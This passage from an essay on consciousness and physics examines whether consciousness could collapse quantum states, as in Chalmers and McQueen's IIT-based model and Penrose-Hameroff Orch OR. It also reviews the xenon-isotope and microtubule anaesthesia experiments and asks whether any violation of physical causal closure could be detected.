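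Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow brief superpositions of conscious states, which collapse gradually. They adapt an equation that physicists use in other theories of collapse:

dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

Here ψ is the system's quantum state, and the term with H gives the change that the Schrödinger equation describes. A is the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average value in the state ψ, dW is a random fluctuation, and λ sets the speed of collapse. If λ is zero, or if A already has a definite value, the last two terms vanish, leaving standard quantum mechanics.

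The random term makes the alternatives' probabilities fluctuate like the money of two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin. The first gambler ends up with all the money 60 percent of the time. Likewise, an alternative that starts with a probability of 60 percent is the outcome of the collapse 60 percent of the time, as the Born rule requires. In place of A, Chalmers and McQueen use a set of quantities that describe a system's cause-effect structure according to IIT. The more the structures in a superposition differ, the faster it collapses.

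Physicists could look for the extra terms, which are the predicted departure from known physics, by testing for interference. When electrons pass through two slits, for example, the two parts of each electron's state interfere and produce a striped pattern on a screen. Collapse would destroy the pattern. By 2019, physicists had observed interference in molecules of around 2,000 atoms.

IIT allows a test with small systems, because it implies that even two units can have some integrated information. A quantum computer could put two units into a superposition of being connected and disconnected. If the usual interference appeared, IIT and rapid collapse by consciousness could not both be true. In 2016, physicists built a somewhat similar device, which put two bits into a superposition of swapping places and staying put, and the superposition survived. But the bits did not affect each other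 in a loop, so their integrated information was probably zero and the combined theory did not predict a collapse.

Chalmers and McQueen think a suitable experiment is probably feasible, and that it would be "foolhardy to bet against" interference in larger and larger systems. If such interference appeared, a supporter of the view that consciousness collapses quantum states could say that only systems with a higher phi are conscious, that collapse is slow, or that IIT is false and some other theory describes the physical side of consciousness. The most direct test, which Chalmers and McQueen call "far-fetched", would be to isolate a person from her surroundings, put her into a superposition of two experiences and look for interference. Finding it would show that consciousness does not collapse quantum states.

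Even if the theory is true, button presses would be no more informative. Collapse follows the Born rule, so each press has the same probability as it would if something unconscious caused the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen accept that consciousness would have only a "dice-rolling role". In the 100-trial experiment, supporters of this theory would expect the same 60 presses as supporters of A and B.

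### Collapse in microtubules

Penrose and Hameroff reverse the order of cause and effect, since they hold that collapse gives rise to consciousness. Penrose starts from gravity. An object in a superposition of two places would curve space and time in two ways at once, and he thinks such a state is unstable. Its lifetime is roughly

τ = ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Heavier objects generally have a larger E_G and collapse sooner. For a superposition to last 25 milliseconds, E_G would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

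Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, contributed the biology. Microtubules are thin tubes of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape and move materials. According to the combined theory, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), microtubules in many neurons share a quantum state, and collapses of this state produce moments of experience.

Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, explains why theories of this kind are new physics and not just interpretations of quantum mechanics. If we seal a system in a box, the Schrödinger equation implies that its superposition will continue, whereas Penrose's theory implies that it will end by itself. An experiment on any sufficiently heavy object could in principle show which happens, so no brain is needed. Salom wrote that no experiment had yet found even slight evidence for any such theory.

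Lajos Diósi proposed a model closely related to Penrose's, which implied that matter emits radiation as it collapses. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* reports that Donadi and colleagues refuted this prediction experimentally. Their result doesn't rule out Penrose's version, which predicts no such radiation. Penrose also thinks that the events behind consciousness go beyond anything an algorithm could compute. That would be very hard to test, because for any finite list of results, there is an algorithm that reproduces it.

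The biological part of the theory is unconfirmed too. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, which tries to strengthen Orch OR, concedes that nobody has proved that microtubules are entangled across neurons. According to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, nobody has demonstrated quantum processing in the microtubules of a living animal. Even if physicists found Penrose's collapse in a laboratory, they would still have to show that it happens in microtubules and that experience accompanies it.

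### The anaesthesia experiments

Supporters of quantum theories often cite experiments on anaesthetics. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li and colleagues (2018) compared four isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas. Isotopes of an element have the same electrons but different numbers of neutrons, and some have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus slightly magnetic. The researchers divided 80 male mice into four groups, one for each isotope. Because xenon is a weak anaesthetic, they added 0.5 percent isoflurane, another anaesthetic. They measured how much xenon it took to stop half of the mice from turning over when placed on their backs.

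| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane | Calculated for xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

Li and colleagues calculated the values in the last column, which include 105 percent xenon, a concentration no mouse could breathe at normal air pressure. By these figures, the isotopes with spin are about 30 percent less potent than those without. Li and colleagues suggest that the isotopes with spin may take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract their own anaesthetic effect.

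Other researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* attributes the difference to pairs of electrons whose chemical reactions depend on nearby nuclear spins. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, object that there is no evidence of such pairs where xenon acts. They propose that spin affects how easily xenon passes through chiral molecules, which differ from their mirror images and are common in living tissue. To test this, they suggest measuring how well each isotope dissolves in oil and how strongly it inhibits a receptor on nerve cells. They stress that every interpretation, including theirs, depends on whether the original result can be reproduced.

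In the rat experiment, reported in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues injected male rats with either an inactive liquid or 0.75 milligrams per kilogram of epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules. They timed how long the rats took to stop righting themselves in 4 percent isoflurane. According to *Conscious active inference II*, a review from the same laboratory, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average after receiving the drug than before. The difference was almost twice the typical spread of the measurements (Cohen's d = 1.9). *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports that a later study broadly replicated the effect and extended it to other drugs that act on microtubules.

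These results are good evidence that microtubules affect how isoflurane works. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) argues that they also fit the hypothesis that consciousness depends on a shared quantum state of microtubules. But neurons also use microtubules to transport materials, so stabilising them could delay anaesthesia in more ordinary ways. A supporter of GNWT could accept these results as a discovery about what neurons need to keep broadcasting. Both animal experiments also rely on the bridging assumption that an animal that stays on its back is unconscious, although a conscious animal with weak muscles would stay there too.

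Experiments on microtubules in solution bear more directly on quantum effects. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that energy travelled 6.6 nanometres along the microtubules without anaesthetic, 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane, another anaesthetic. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether clinical concentrations of anaesthetics also reduce the light that groups of tubulin molecules emit together.

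None of these experiments, completed or proposed, tests a departure from known physics. Nuclear spin and the transfer of energy between molecules are part of standard quantum mechanics, and someone who rejects Penrose's theory of collapse could make the same predictions. The experiments can help show which molecules an anaesthetic acts on and which of their properties matter.

### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

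The lack of any confirmed departure counts against these proposals only to the extent that experiments could have found one. In *A dualist theory of experience*, Saad (2025) distinguishes closure, which rules out violations whether or not anyone could detect them, from observational closure, which rules out only violations that an experiment could reveal without breaking the laws of nature. Saad also mentions a still weaker requirement, that a theory fit the evidence we have now.

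The evidence supports the weakest of these claims best. We can be sure, for instance, that experiences do not make people immune to gravity. But Saad thinks researchers cannot yet rule out a small, nonphysical influence on how neurons fire, which ordinary brain processes could then amplify into a movement.

Saad doesn't estimate how large this influence could be, but a rough calculation suggests that measurements of energy could easily miss it. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat. If careful measurements of the energy she takes in and gives off agree to within 1 percent, one watt could be unaccounted for. The energy of random thermal motion at body temperature, which gives a rough scale for small changes in a molecule, is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One watt would supply that amount more than 10²⁰ times a second.

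Recordings from single cells are a more sensitive test. Suppose physics gives a cell a 50 percent chance of firing on each trial and experience raises this to 50.5 percent. After n trials, the random error in the observed proportion is about 0.5/√n, so it takes 40,000 trials for the shift to be twice the error. The experimenter would also have to know that physics predicts 50 percent. Physiologists usually estimate how readily a cell fires by recording from it, because nobody can calculate this from the cell's atoms. If experience always shifted the chance slightly, their estimates would already include the shift. Comparing the cell in waking and anaesthetised animals would not solve this problem, because the anaesthetic also changes the cell's chemistry.

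The effect that Chalmers and McQueen describe would be even easier to miss. In a warm brain, constant contact with surrounding molecules hides interference whether or not collapse occurs, and the results of collapse follow the usual probabilities. Consciousness could therefore be collapsing quantum states in every waking brain without ordinary brain recordings showing it. Past physiology gives good evidence against large and frequent disturbances of nerve cells, much weaker evidence against small biases, and almost no evidence against this kind of collapse.

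### What would happen if physics absorbed the departure

Suppose Libet's patient did report a tingling, and repeated tests ruled out stray currents. Physicists would want to know how the field weakens with distance, whether it carries energy and which cells it affects. Once they had equations for it, they might well count it as another physical field. Every event in the experiment would then have a sufficient physical cause, so closure would hold again in the expanded physics.

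Kleiner and Hartmann allow for this in their definitions, because they expect N, the physical events that natural science determines, to change as science progresses. Theory C violates closure if N contains 60 presses. But if experimenters counted 70, and physicists found a law that explained the extra ten, N would then contain 70, and C would obey closure without any change to the theory. If N already includes future discoveries, C would have obeyed closure all along.

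On Montero and Papineau's definition of "physical", however, a fundamentally mental field would not restore closure, no matter how good its equations were. Chalmers and McQueen describe two versions of their theory. In the materialist version, consciousness is a complex physical property, such as having enough integrated information, and a new law of physics makes that property cause collapse. In the dualist version, a nonphysical experience causes collapse, and another law correlates the experience with the state of the brain. Physicists could use the same equation for both, so by confirming it they would not learn whether they had refuted closure or only discovered more physics.

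### Theories that predict the same departure

Chalmers and McQueen accept that if consciousness and its physical correlate always occur together, no experiment can show which of them triggers collapse. They choose consciousness for philosophical reasons. The law of collapse would then concern a fundamental property, if consciousness is one, and experience would have the causal role that most people think it has.

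The same limit follows from Kleiner and Hartmann's equation O(T) = d(P(T)), although they do not draw this conclusion. A theory's physical events determine the results it allows whether or not the theory obeys closure. According to theory C, experience causes the ten extra presses. Let D be a theory on which an unknown law of physics makes the same nerve cells fire on the same ten trials, whatever the participant experiences. C and D include the same physical events, so P(C) = P(D) and therefore

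O(C) = d(P(C)) = d(P(D)) = O(D)

N does not appear in this argument, so the argument holds whether or not closure is true. An experimenter can distinguish A and B from C and D by counting presses, but not A from B or C from D. Giving up closure therefore helps only when the theories she is comparing have different physical accounts.

Saad's own theory, delegatory dualism, shows that someone can reject causal closure without making any new prediction. On this theory, when a brain state would have caused a wince, it delegates causing the wince to a nonphysical pain, which produces the same movement. Saad compares this to a major and a sergeant who both order their troops to advance: the troops obey the major, but they would have advanced on the sergeant's order alone. The wince has no sufficient physical cause, so causal closure is false, yet the body moves exactly as physics predicts. But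 the theory satisfies closure as Kleiner and Hartmann define it, because delegation changes no physical events. Saad accepts that the theory makes the same predictions as physicalism and epiphenomenalism. Observing a violation of closure would refute the theory, although the theory implies that an unobservable violation occurs whenever pain makes someone wince.

A confirmed departure could still give scientists a reason to favour one theory of consciousness. Suppose supporters of IIT predicted, and experiments confirmed, that quantum states collapse whenever a system's phi passes a certain value, whatever its other properties. Phi, which IIT identifies with consciousness, would then have a special place in physics, and this would be a remarkable coincidence if phi had nothing to do with experience. But a supporter of GNWT could accept the new law and still hold that experience begins only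 when the brain broadcasts information. She would predict the same collapses, so IIT's supporters would need some other reason to think that the systems causing them feel anything.
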